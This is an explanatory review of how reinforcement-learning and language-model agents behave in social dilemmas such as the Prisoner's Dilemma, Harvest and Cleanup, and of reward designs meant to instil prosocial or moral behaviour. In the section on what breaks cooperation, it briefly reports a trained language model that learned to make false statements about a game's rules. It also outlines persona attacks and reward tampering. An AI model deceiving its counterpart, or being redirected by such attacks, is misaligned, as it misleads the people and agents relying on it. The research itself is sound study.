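# Prosocial and moral behaviour learned by AI agents: robustness to hidden information and adversaries

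## What is a social dilemma for a learning agent?

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. The usual example is a fishing fleet, where each boat earns more by casting an extra net but the fishery collapses if every boat casts one. Economists, biologists and philosophers have studied such situations for decades through small games with numerical payoffs. Computer scientists now use those games, and larger ones with the same structure, to train and test artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions and learn from the results. Social dilemmas also arise outside the laboratory. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which crawlers gathering training data for language models competed for the same small code-hosting sites and knocked some of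 them offline.

In this literature, an agent cooperates when it gives up some of its own reward to benefit the group, and defects when it benefits itself in a way that harms the group.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the best-known social dilemma, the Prisoner's Dilemma, at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give it these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

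| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection is the better choice whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator it earns 4 instead of 3, and against a defector 1 instead of 0. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

The four payoffs in the table can be written as letters. R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3 in the table), P the punishment for mutual defection (1), T the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator (4), and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if at least one of T > R and P > S also holds. They call T > R greed, because it tempts a player to exploit a cooperator, and P > S fear, because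 it gives a player a reason to defect to avoid the sucker's payoff. The condition 2R > T + S rules out games in which two players would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |

How to train cooperation depends on why agents defect. In Stag Hunt, a player who trusts its partner has no reason to defect, because cooperating earns 4 and exploiting the partner earns only 3. In Chicken, trust is not enough, because a player who is sure the other will cooperate gains most by defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players have two motives to defect, fear of being exploited and temptation to exploit, so training has to address both.

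If the same two players meet again, each can base its next move on the other's last one, so defecting now can reduce a player's later rewards. The classic example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 3 a round. A player who always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each round after that, and one who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 4 and 0 in turn, an average of 2. Suppose the game has no known last round and a player values each round at a fraction γ of the one before. Steady cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − γ) and steady defection 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so even a purely selfish player does best to cooperate with tit-for-tat if γ exceeds one third.

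Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, explain why tit-for-tat is popular. Defectors gain little from it, it earns the full cooperative payoff with other reciprocators, it lets players return to cooperation after a mistake, and a partner can easily understand it. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the pair will trade retaliations until one of them lets a defection pass. Repetition also does not guarantee cooperation. The best reply to a partner who always defects is still to defect, and Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that giving agents a memory does not remove this bad equilibrium.

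### Agents that learn, from grid worlds to language models

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, usually as a probability for each available action. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. Nobody tells the agent whether to cooperate or defect. If it receives only the game reward, which is the payoff the game gives out, training strengthens whatever behaviour raises that payoff.

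Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such learners in one world. Each learner's situation shifts as the others change, so a lesson from early training can be wrong later. The standard mathematical description is a partially observable Markov game, which has five ingredients:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted;
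- a reward function for each agent;
- an observation function, which determines how much of the state each agent sees.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. The simplest case is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one fully visible state. Partial observability means that an agent sees only part of the state, or does not see the actions or rewards of others. This directly affects reciprocity because, as Lerer and Peysakhovich note, an agent that rewards cooperation from the previous round has to remember whether it happened.

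A language model can also serve as a policy. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) prompted a small Google model, Gemma2-2b-it, with the payoff table above, both players' last moves, and an instruction to answer "action1" or "action2". The model's answer counted as its move. The prompt never mentioned prisoners or cooperation, so that the model could not simply recite what it had learned about a famous game.

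The researchers then fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further. They used proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that raised the probability of answers that earned reward. Any answer other than the two labels brought a penalty. A second penalty kept the model's word probabilities close to the original ones, so that it would not lose its command of language. The model's training partner was either a fixed tit-for-tat program or another learning model. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a different method, supervised fine-tuning, in which the researchers computed the best moves for a given set of preferences and trained GPT-4o to reproduce them. With either method, the designer has to decide what to teach. Piche and colleagues found that selfish training makes language models greedy, so game reward alone is a poor choice.

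### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In a table of payoffs, cooperation is a single move, but a fishing crew cooperates or defects through how fast and where it fishes over months. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to model such behaviour. It is a partially observable Markov game in which cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies, and the long-run returns of those policies satisfy the inequalities above.

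To check the condition, they trained pairs of agents in an apple-collecting game called Gathering, where an agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes its rival from play. The agents learned aggressive policies when apples were scarce and peaceful ones when apples were plentiful. The researchers then played the two kinds of policy against each other and entered the average returns in a two-by-two table. Most of the tables that met the definition of a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The labels involve judgement, because aggression comes in degrees and researchers have to choose the thresholds at which a policy counts as cooperative or defecting.

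The table also leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where hitting a rival with the beam takes more skill than picking apples. Agents with larger networks defected less in Wolfpack, a hunting game where cooperation requires coordination.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the definition to larger groups. It uses a Schelling diagram, which plots the average returns of cooperators and defectors against the number of cooperators. Greed means that defectors do better than cooperators when many others cooperate, and fear means that they do better when few others cooperate.

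Three grid-world games recur in this research. In Coins, two players move on a 5 × 5 board where coins of two colours appear, and each player owns one colour. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so the pair loses 1 point overall. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) describes a version in which both players see the whole board.

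Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which individuals profit by depleting a resource they all share. Apples are worth 1 point each and grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. If the agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends. Cooperating means leaving apples unpicked where few are left.

Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which individuals must make a sacrifice to provide something that all of them enjoy. Apples grow in a field only if somebody goes elsewhere to clear waste from the water supply, and at the start there is too much waste for any apples to grow. An agent free-rides if it stays in the field and benefits from the cleaning without doing any.

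Versions of these games differ in details that affect comparisons. Hughes and colleagues used five agents, each with a view of 15 × 15 squares. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses the same view size, and in its Harvest game an agent can give up 1 point to fine another 50. Gallego's *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses a ten-agent Cleanup game in which an agent also loses a point for each cleaning shot.

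### Measuring how a group fares

A single agent's return is a poor measure of how the group does. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed four measures of group outcomes, which later work still uses. Here, Gᵢ is the return of agent i and N is the number of agents.

- Collective return, or efficiency, is the sum of all Gᵢ divided by the number of time steps.
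- Equality is 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Gᵢ), or one minus the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes. Two agents with returns of 30 and 10 score 0.75.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. Steady picking over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and an orchard that is empty by step 100 gives less than 100.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to sitting out a time-out after a hit from another agent's beam. It has no direct counterpart in versions where the beam only imposes a fine.

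Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. Gallego had language models write policies as computer programs, and one method of improving the prompts could end with every agent cleaning and none eating. In that case equality was a perfect 1.00, but collective return was −2.87.

Perolat and colleagues studied twelve selfish learners in a forerunner of Harvest. The agents first learned to pick apples so efficiently that they destroyed the stock, and at the low point they gathered less than half as much as when they moved at random. Then they learned to shoot one another. Agents that were shot went into time-out and could not eat, so collective return and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, while peace declined. *Gossip Agents* (2026) concludes that, in Harvest generally, sustainability comes from excluding competitors and has little to do with voluntary restraint.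 A high sustainability score is therefore weak evidence of cooperation unless peace is also high.

Current language models still have trouble with these dilemmas. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) placed eight models, including GPT-6 versions and Claude Opus 5.5, in variants of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. Teams of five copies of one model played five trials on the same map, and each agent saw only its own rewards. In the Cleanup variant, nearly every model's team left the cleaning to fewer agents as the trials went on. In the Harvest variant, every team exhausted the orchard, though Claude Opus 5.5's took much longer.

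The researchers also mixed five different models in one team. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after two of the others had almost stopped. Its return was much lower than in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The ranking of the models is uncertain because the researchers sampled only three configurations per game. The evidence that teams exhaust the orchards is stronger, since every team did so.

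### Behaviour, preference and reason

Prosocial behaviour benefits others and requires the agent to give something up, whatever its motive. An agent that maximises only its own reward can still behave this way. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a selfish learner in the game Coins against different fixed partners. It learned to cooperate with a partner that reciprocated and to exploit one that always cooperated. The learner's reward function was the same in both cases, so whether it cooperated depended on its partner.

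An agent has a prosocial preference when its objective includes the payoffs of others as well as its own. Hughes and colleagues distinguish the reward that comes from the game from the subjective reward that the agent learns from, which can include a penalty for unequal outcomes. A moral reward is also part of the agent's objective, and encodes a principle such as maximizing total welfare or not betraying a cooperator. One way to tell a prosocial preference from self-interested cooperation is to remove the selfish benefit of cooperating and see whether the agent still cooperates.

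Acting for a moral reason requires still more, because the principle has to play a part in how the agent reaches its choice. *MoralReason* (2025) criticises earlier moral fine-tuning, including that of Tennant and colleagues, for shaping outputs while disregarding the reasoning behind them. This question hardly arises for small networks, and Leibo and colleagues say that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit". Language models at least leave written traces. In the mixed Harvest team of Guo and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped leaving apples to regrow after writing that "Apples held back mostly go to others". The note is imperfect evidence of what drove the choice, but it suggests that the agent had earlier held back to increase its own later harvest.

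### What can break cooperation

An agent that cooperates in training may later face conditions that training did not include, such as missing information. An agent that sees only a small part of the Harvest map cannot tell how many apples are left elsewhere, and it may not know what the others have earned. Not knowing others' rewards is a problem for methods that teach fairness by comparing them. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, observe that such methods often assume that agents can see each other's rewards, even when their view of the map is limited.

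Hidden effort is a separate difficulty. In Cleanup, the waste lies away from the apple field, so an agent busy harvesting may never see who cleaned. It then cannot reciprocate by rewarding the agents that cleaned or punishing those that did not.

Other agents can exploit a cooperator even when no information is hidden. A partner that always defects earns 4 a round against an unconditional cooperator, which earns 0. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports earlier findings that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation in language models but also leave them more open to exploitation by self-interested agents. A partner that learns is more dangerous than one with a fixed strategy, because it can search for its target's weaknesses. Piche and colleagues trained a model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B in a bargaining game, and the trained model learned to make false statements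 about the rules, which its opponent accepted.

A selfish partner, whether or not it learns, pursues only its own payoff and follows the rules of the game. An adversary may instead tamper with what the agent reads or the rewards it receives. A prompt that falsely reports the partner's last move as a defection will make a tit-for-tat player punish a cooperator. A persona attack adds text to a language model's input that assigns it a character at odds with its trained values. Someone who controls the rewards during further training can change the policy itself.

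## How is concern for others put into an agent's reward?

A reinforcement learning agent is trained to maximise its reward, so the most direct way to make it take account of others is to change that reward while leaving the game itself as it is. Some designs add a term for the other players' results to the game reward. Others drop the game reward during training and reward the agent only for following a moral rule.

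*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) draws on interdependence theory, from social psychology, to put concern for others into an agent's reward. The theory distinguishes a game's given matrix, which lists the payoffs set by the rules, from its effective matrix, which lists how much a particular player values the same outcomes. Changing an agent's reward changes its effective matrix, which shows the agent's best move under the new reward.

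The calculations below use the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Defecting always earns a selfish player 1 point more than cooperating, so a moral term has to outweigh that point to make cooperating the better choice.

### A share in the other player's payoff

The simplest design adds a fraction w of the other player's payoff to the agent's own:

U = own payoff + w × other's payoff

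If the other player cooperates, the agent's reward is 3 + 3w for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the other player defects, its reward is 4w for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases if w is above 1/3 and worse in both if w is below it, so no value of the weight w makes the agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. At w = 1/2, the agent's reward against a defector is 2 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting, so it keeps cooperating even though it earns 0 in the game and its partner earns 4.

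Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, express the same idea with the reward (1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff. In this form, the threshold of 1/3 becomes α > 1/4. An agent with α = 1/2 weighs both payoffs equally, and one with α = 1 counts only its partner's.

Peysakhovich and Lerer added a share of the partner's payoff to an agent's reward in Stag Hunt, a game where mistrust is the only obstacle to cooperation. In one version, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. A selfish player should then cooperate only if it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is above 1/2. Adding a quarter of the partner's payoff to its reward lowers this threshold to 1/5. Peysakhovich and Lerer also proved, for a simple model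 of learning, that making even one of the two players prosocial enough leaves joint cooperation as the only stable outcome. In their simulations, one prosocial player helped almost as much as two. A designer who cares only about an agent's own score may therefore still have a reason to make it prosocial.

The benefit was less reliable in groups of five. When four players each interacted only with a central fifth player, making that player prosocial could greatly change the outcome. When everyone interacted with everyone, even making several players prosocial sometimes made no difference. The researchers also warn against values of α near 1, at which an agent may learn behaviour that lowers both its own payoff and the total. Up to α = 1/2, an agent sacrifices its own payoff only if the total rises.

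### Penalties for inequality

Inequity aversion penalises differences between payoffs. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the formula in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games, and Hughes and colleagues adapted it for reinforcement learning. For agent i among N players with payoffs r, it is:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

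Here α sets the penalty for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy, and β sets the penalty for earning more, which they liken to guilt.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection keep their values of 3 and 1 because both players receive the same amount. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 4 − 4β, which is less than 3 if β exceeds 1/4. Cooperating with a defector is worth −4α, which is always less than the 1 from mutual defection. An agent with enough guilt therefore does best to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. If both agents have enough guilt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, as in Stag Hunt, and the outcome depends on whether the agents trust each other to cooperate.

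The agent should cooperate if it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is above (1 + 4α)/(4α + 4β). With β = 1/2, this threshold is 1/2 without envy (α = 0) and 3/4 with α = 1/2, because envy further reduces the agent's reward when it cooperates and its partner defects. Envy therefore makes cooperation harder in a single round. It can promote cooperation only if the agent has another way to act on its envy, such as fining a defector.

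McKee and colleagues used social value orientation, a psychological measure of how a person prefers to divide rewards with others. They turned it into a target angle. The observed angle is

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

It is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others get everything. The agent then learns from

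U = own reward − w × |target angle − θ|

Suppose an agent loses more than 1 point of reward for missing its target by 45°. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with a 45° target then cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, as an agent with inequity aversion does. An agent with a 90° target cooperates with both.

The angle measures how the players divide the reward, not the total. Two players who earn 1 each meet a 45° target just as well as two who earn 3 each. The results in Cleanup fit this. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. The average total reward was 563.8 when every agent had a 90° target, but only 1.1 when every agent had a 45° target, hardly better than the −9.9 of selfish populations.

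A population of pure altruists still needs some agents to eat the apples, and the reward can end up very unequally shared. In a variant of Harvest, altruistic populations earned 1,553 in total and selfish ones 588, but the altruists' equality score was only 0.29, compared with 0.90 for the selfish agents. Most of the altruists worked for the benefit of others while a few collected nearly all the reward.

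### Moral theories as rewards

The main philosophical theories of what makes an action right lead to different rewards. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi defined four basic moral rewards for two-player games in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their moral agents learned only from these rewards, so the game's points affected an agent's learning only if its reward formula included them.

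- **Utilitarian:** own payoff + other's payoff. This reflects the view that an action is right if it produces the most total welfare.
- **Deontological:** −ξ for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. Deontological theories judge an action by whether it respects a duty or norm, here a norm against betraying a cooperator.
- **Equality:** 1 − |own payoff − other's payoff| / (own payoff + other's payoff). This treats fairness as a virtue. The reward is 1 if the payoffs are equal and 0 if one player gets everything.
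- **Kindness:** ξ for cooperating, whatever the other player does, and 0 for defecting.

The researchers set ξ to 5, roughly the largest payoff in their games. In the survey *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) also list the option of setting an agent's reward to the lowest payoff that any player receives. The idea comes from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose how to distribute goods without knowing what position they will occupy.

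The table gives the effective matrix for most of the designs so far. It uses w = 1/2 for the weight on the other's payoff, α = β = 1/2 for inequity aversion, and a penalty of 2 points for every 45° from the target angle.

| Reward | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, other defects | Agent defects, other cooperates | Both defect | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
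| Game reward only | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | defect | defect |
| Weight on other's payoff | 4.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | cooperate | cooperate |
| Inequity aversion | 3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | cooperate | defect |
| 45° target | 3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | cooperate | defect |
| 90° target | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | cooperate | cooperate |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | cooperate | cooperate |
| Equality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | cooperate | defect |
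| Lowest payoff | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | cooperate | defect |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | cooperate | cooperate |

Rewards based on equality and on the lowest payoff favour the same replies, but only the lowest-payoff reward is higher for mutual cooperation than for mutual defection. In experiments by Tennant and colleagues, two agents rewarded for equality ended in mutual defection in half of the runs when they played each other. Longer training slowly brought them to full cooperation, although the equality reward is the same for both outcomes.

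Utilitarian and kind agents also make the same choices in this game, but the utilitarian reward depends on how an action changes the payoffs, while the kindness reward depends on the action's label. A designer who uses the kindness reward has to decide in advance which actions count as kind. That is easy in a game with two moves and much harder in Cleanup, where cooperation depends on an agent's whole policy.

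The deontological reward is missing from the table because it depends on the previous round. If the other player has just cooperated, the agent gets 0 for cooperating and −5 for defecting. If the other player has just defected, the agent gets 0 either way. The formula therefore gives no reason to cooperate with a persistent defector. Tennant and colleagues' deontological agents did so anyway, and selfish opponents exploited them in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some detail of the learning procedure, such as how the program breaks ties, must have led them to cooperate.

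Adding the game reward would remove the tie. With ξ above 1, an agent that looks one round ahead would then do best to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, as in tit-for-tat.

### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

In a grid world, an agent has to discover how to cooperate, and the effects of its choices may show up much later. Hughes and colleagues tested whether inequity aversion would help groups of five agents cooperate in two such worlds, Cleanup and Harvest.

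They first had to adapt the formula, because players seldom pick apples at the same instant. Comparing rewards step by step would make every apple look like an injustice. Each agent instead compared running totals in which older rewards fade:

eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how fast the total fades. Every agent could see every player's total. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The guilt weight β is not comparable to the threshold of 1/4 in the matrix game, because each apple stays in the running total for many steps.

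Selfish agents failed in both games. In Cleanup, envy did not help, but groups learned to cooperate when all five agents had guilt. Two of the five regularly cleared large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward was high.

In Harvest, guilt in all five agents brought a small improvement. Envy brought a much larger one, even when only one agent had it. The envious agent fined agents that overharvested, which made overharvesting unprofitable. This saved the orchard, but the group lost a large part of its reward to fines.

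Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what each game requires. In Cleanup, an agent that earns more than the others can shrink the gap fastest by clearing waste, since this grows apples for them. Fining a free-rider does not make cleaning any more attractive. In Harvest, agents have to leave apples alone, and guilt is a poor signal of when to do so because it fluctuates as the arrangement of apples changes. Agents can instead fine another agent just as it takes too much.

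Delaying the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest removed the benefit. This supports the researchers' view that inequity aversion gives agents an early warning. The penalty for inequality comes immediately, while the damage from selfish behaviour comes too late for a learner to connect it with its cause.

Some smaller two-player games tested the penalties with no shared resource to protect. Guilty agents pressed a button that sent their remaining apples to a partner who had none, although they could only lose points by doing so. Envious agents pressed a button that removed the apples of a partner who had more, although this gained them nothing in the game. Envy therefore does not count as concern for others. It helped the group in Harvest because the agents that earned the most there also did the damage.

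Guilt worked in Cleanup only if most of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". The agents also needed to know everyone's rewards. Equal rewards are a doubtful aim when agents differ in ability.

### Sharing a partner's distress

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, based the reward on need instead of points. Their agents have to keep an internal energy level near a set point, much as an animal regulates its body. A number called the drive, D, measures how far an agent is from that point, and the agent earns reward whenever its drive falls. Coupling adds half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

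D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The agent then earns reward for relieving its partner's shortage as well as its own.

The first test imitated experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent had food and chose at each step whether to eat it or pass it to its partner, which could only wait. Each agent's energy was either high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low unless it received food. The episode ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row.

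In this set-up, low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. When a coupled agent with high energy feeds a hungry partner, it gains half of that, 1.47, but runs a 10% risk of losing 2.94 because it has not eaten. An uncoupled agent that fed its partner would run the same risk and gain nothing.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with the food, varying whether it was coupled to its partner and whether it could see the partner's energy. Over 20 runs of each version, the uncoupled agents did not learn to share, even when they could see the partner's energy. Both kinds of coupled agent gave their partners enough food to sustain them. Those that could not see the partner's energy passed food often and indiscriminately, while those that could see it passed food more often when the partner's energy was low.

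As expected, seeing a partner's need was not enough to make an agent help, because an uncoupled agent's reward does not depend on its partner. The result shows that detecting a need and having a motive to relieve it are separate parts of the design. The same pattern appeared in a one-dimensional grid, where the agent had to carry food to its partner, and in a two-dimensional field, where either agent could become too weak to move.

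Coupling resembles the weight w on another's payoff, except that food counts for more the hungrier its recipient is. This is because energy in the grid varies continuously and the drive is the square of energy's distance from zero. Suppose the agent's energy is −0.1, its partner's is −0.5, and a piece of food adds 0.1. Eating the food lowers the agent's own drive by 0.01. Passing it on lowers the partner's drive by 0.09, and half of that, 0.045, counts towards the agent's reward. A coupled agent therefore has reason to feed whichever of them is worse off, and no reason to overfeed its partner.

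In the earlier experiments, the simulation supplied the partner's true energy level. In the last one, the agent saw only an outward expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed network computed from the partner's energy. The agent had the same network, so it could learn how its own expressions related to its own energy and use that to estimate its partner's energy.

In the grid, coupled agents with a trained decoder kept both agents alive for 2,147 steps on average, and for 2,812 if they also observed the decoded energy level. Agents that only observed the partner lasted around 350 steps. Coupled agents with an untrained decoder reached between 1,125 and 1,628 steps, with wide variation. The researchers had not expected this result and could not fully explain it. The method assumes that both agents express the same state in the same way.

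### Altruism and fairness in one formula

A weight on others' payoffs makes an agent generous but easy to exploit, and an equality reward can leave a group equally badly off. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, posted in July 2026, combines generosity and fairness in a formula that economists use for other purposes:

U = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

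Here α is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ, which is at most 1, controls fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, which ignores inequality. (The paper's text gives ρ = 0 for this case, which does not match its formula.) As ρ falls, an uneven division is worth less than an even one with the same total. For example, with α = ρ = 1/2, payoffs of 2 and 2 are worth 2, but payoffs of 4 and 0 are worth 1. At very negative values of ρ, only the lower payoff matters.

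The fairness term can also protect the agent from exploitation. The researchers chose α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 for Cleanup. With those settings in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a defector is worth 0.67 and mutual defection is worth 1, so the agent defects against a defector. Under a weighted sum with the same α, those outcomes would be worth 2.8 and 1, so the agent would cooperate and be exploited. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 under both formulas.

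The agents applied the formula to expected future returns, whereas Hughes and colleagues' agents compared past rewards. The main experiment used two agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where cleaning shots failed half the time. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs with the combined reward, compared with two of ten with inequity aversion. Agents that learned from the group's average reward always split into one that cleaned and one that ate, because that reward does not depend on who does the work. The combined reward also produced the highest total, 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.18 for the group reward and 0.14 for inequity aversion.

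Lowering α made the agents clean more, though at extremely low values the work and rewards were shared very unequally. Lowering ρ spread the work and rewards more evenly and left the amount of cleaning about the same.

The evidence is narrower than the main result suggests. In ordinary Cleanup, the counts were six and three out of ten, too close to establish an advantage with so few runs. In Harvest, the combined reward did best, but each method was run with only one random seed. The paper has a reference line for a 2022 conference and compares mainly against the method from 2018.

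### Can one number hold several principles?

The most common way to combine moral principles in a reward is to add them. Tennant and colleagues built a mixed agent whose reward was β × equality + (1 − β) × kindness, with each term scaled from 0 to 1. With equal weights, it behaved almost exactly like an agent rewarded only for kindness, and selfish opponents exploited it. Only a very high weight on equality made it more defensive.

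The study's Prisoner's Dilemma paid each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If only one player cooperated, the cooperator got 1 and the defector got 4. Cooperating with a defector therefore scores 0.4 for equality and 1 for kindness, an average of 0.7, while defecting scores 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. If the payoffs are instead 3, 1, 0 and 4 in the same order, cooperating with a defector scores 0 for equality, and both averages are 0.5. The same weights thus favour cooperating with a defector in the first game but favour neither action in the second. A designer cannot choose the weights by deciding how much each principle matters in general, because their effect depends on the payoffs.

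Another approach is to rank the principles. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small environments based on the trolley problem, in which an agent can save some people by harming others. A "morality chain" lists the relevant norms in order of priority. Each norm gets a score from 0 to 1 and a weight large enough that the smallest improvement that matters outweighs all the norms below it combined. If that smallest improvement is 0.01, two norms get weights of 200 and 1.

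In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can pull a lever, which makes the trolley kill three others instead, or push one person into its path, which kills only that person. One norm forbids harming somebody by direct personal action, and the other requires minimising deaths.

| Action | No personal harm | Fewest deaths | Total if personal harm ranks first | Total if deaths rank first |
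|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

If the ban on personal harm ranks first, the best action is to pull the lever, and the number of deaths only decides between the two permitted actions. But the best action is to push if the number of deaths ranks first.

Rosen and colleagues object to reducing morality to a single reward or a yes-or-no constraint, because human norms are more varied and depend on context. Their own overall score is also a single number, though they also report a score for each norm. They acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent a tragic dilemma, in which two conflicting norms have equal force.

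In their experiments, however, an agent trained on a single reward, the task reward minus a weighted moral cost, had the highest moral score in all 14 comparisons. It was compared with agents that treated the moral cost as a limit, an agent that ignored it, and random behaviour. Its lead over random behaviour was small in one self-sacrifice scenario, where the scores were 0.996 and 0.955. The results show that a single reward can teach an agent to follow a given ranking, but they cannot settle the objection, because the test score uses the same ranking and weights as the moral cost and would miss anything that the ranking and weights leave out.

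The equal mix of kindness and equality can produce the same reward whichever principle the agent neglects. In the game that pays 3, 0, 4 and 1, an agent gets 0.5 for cooperating with a defector, which is kind but unequal, and 0.5 for mutual defection, which is equal but unkind. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases from the reward alone. The survey by Tennant and colleagues points to multi-objective reinforcement learning, some forms of which keep a separate score for each principle. Such an agent can still take only one action at a time, so its designer has to supply a rule for choosing when the scores favour different actions.

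## What happens when agents with different values learn together?

A moral reward shapes what an agent learns to value, but the outcome of a game also depends on what the agent's partners are learning at the same time. An agent that learns to be kind may meet another kind agent, or a selfish one that learns it can defect without penalty. Tennant and colleagues studied these interactions first in pairs of agents, then in populations whose members chose their own partners.

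### Pairs of learners

The experiments with pairs covered every combination of six agents: one selfish agent and five with a utilitarian, deontological, equality, kindness or mixed reward. Each pair played one game for 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The agents saw both players' last moves. They began by moving at random and gradually switched to what they had learned.

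The table shows how often the main outcomes occurred at the end of training. It groups four of the moral agents (all but the equality agent) as "cooperative" because they behaved alike.

| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative agents | 100% mutual cooperation | 100% mutual cooperation | 100% mutual cooperation |
| Selfish and cooperative | 100% exploitation | over 40% mutual cooperation, about 56% exploitation | over 55% mutual cooperation, up to 43% exploitation |
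| Selfish and equality | 100% mutual defection | 34% mutual cooperation | 45% mutual cooperation, 42% mutual defection |
| Two equality agents | 50% mutual defection | 40% mutual defection | 48% mutual defection |
| Two selfish agents | 100% mutual defection | 21% mutual cooperation | 36% mutual defection |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent did well only when it had moral agents to exploit. It earned 4 points a round with a cooperative partner but only 2 with another selfish agent.

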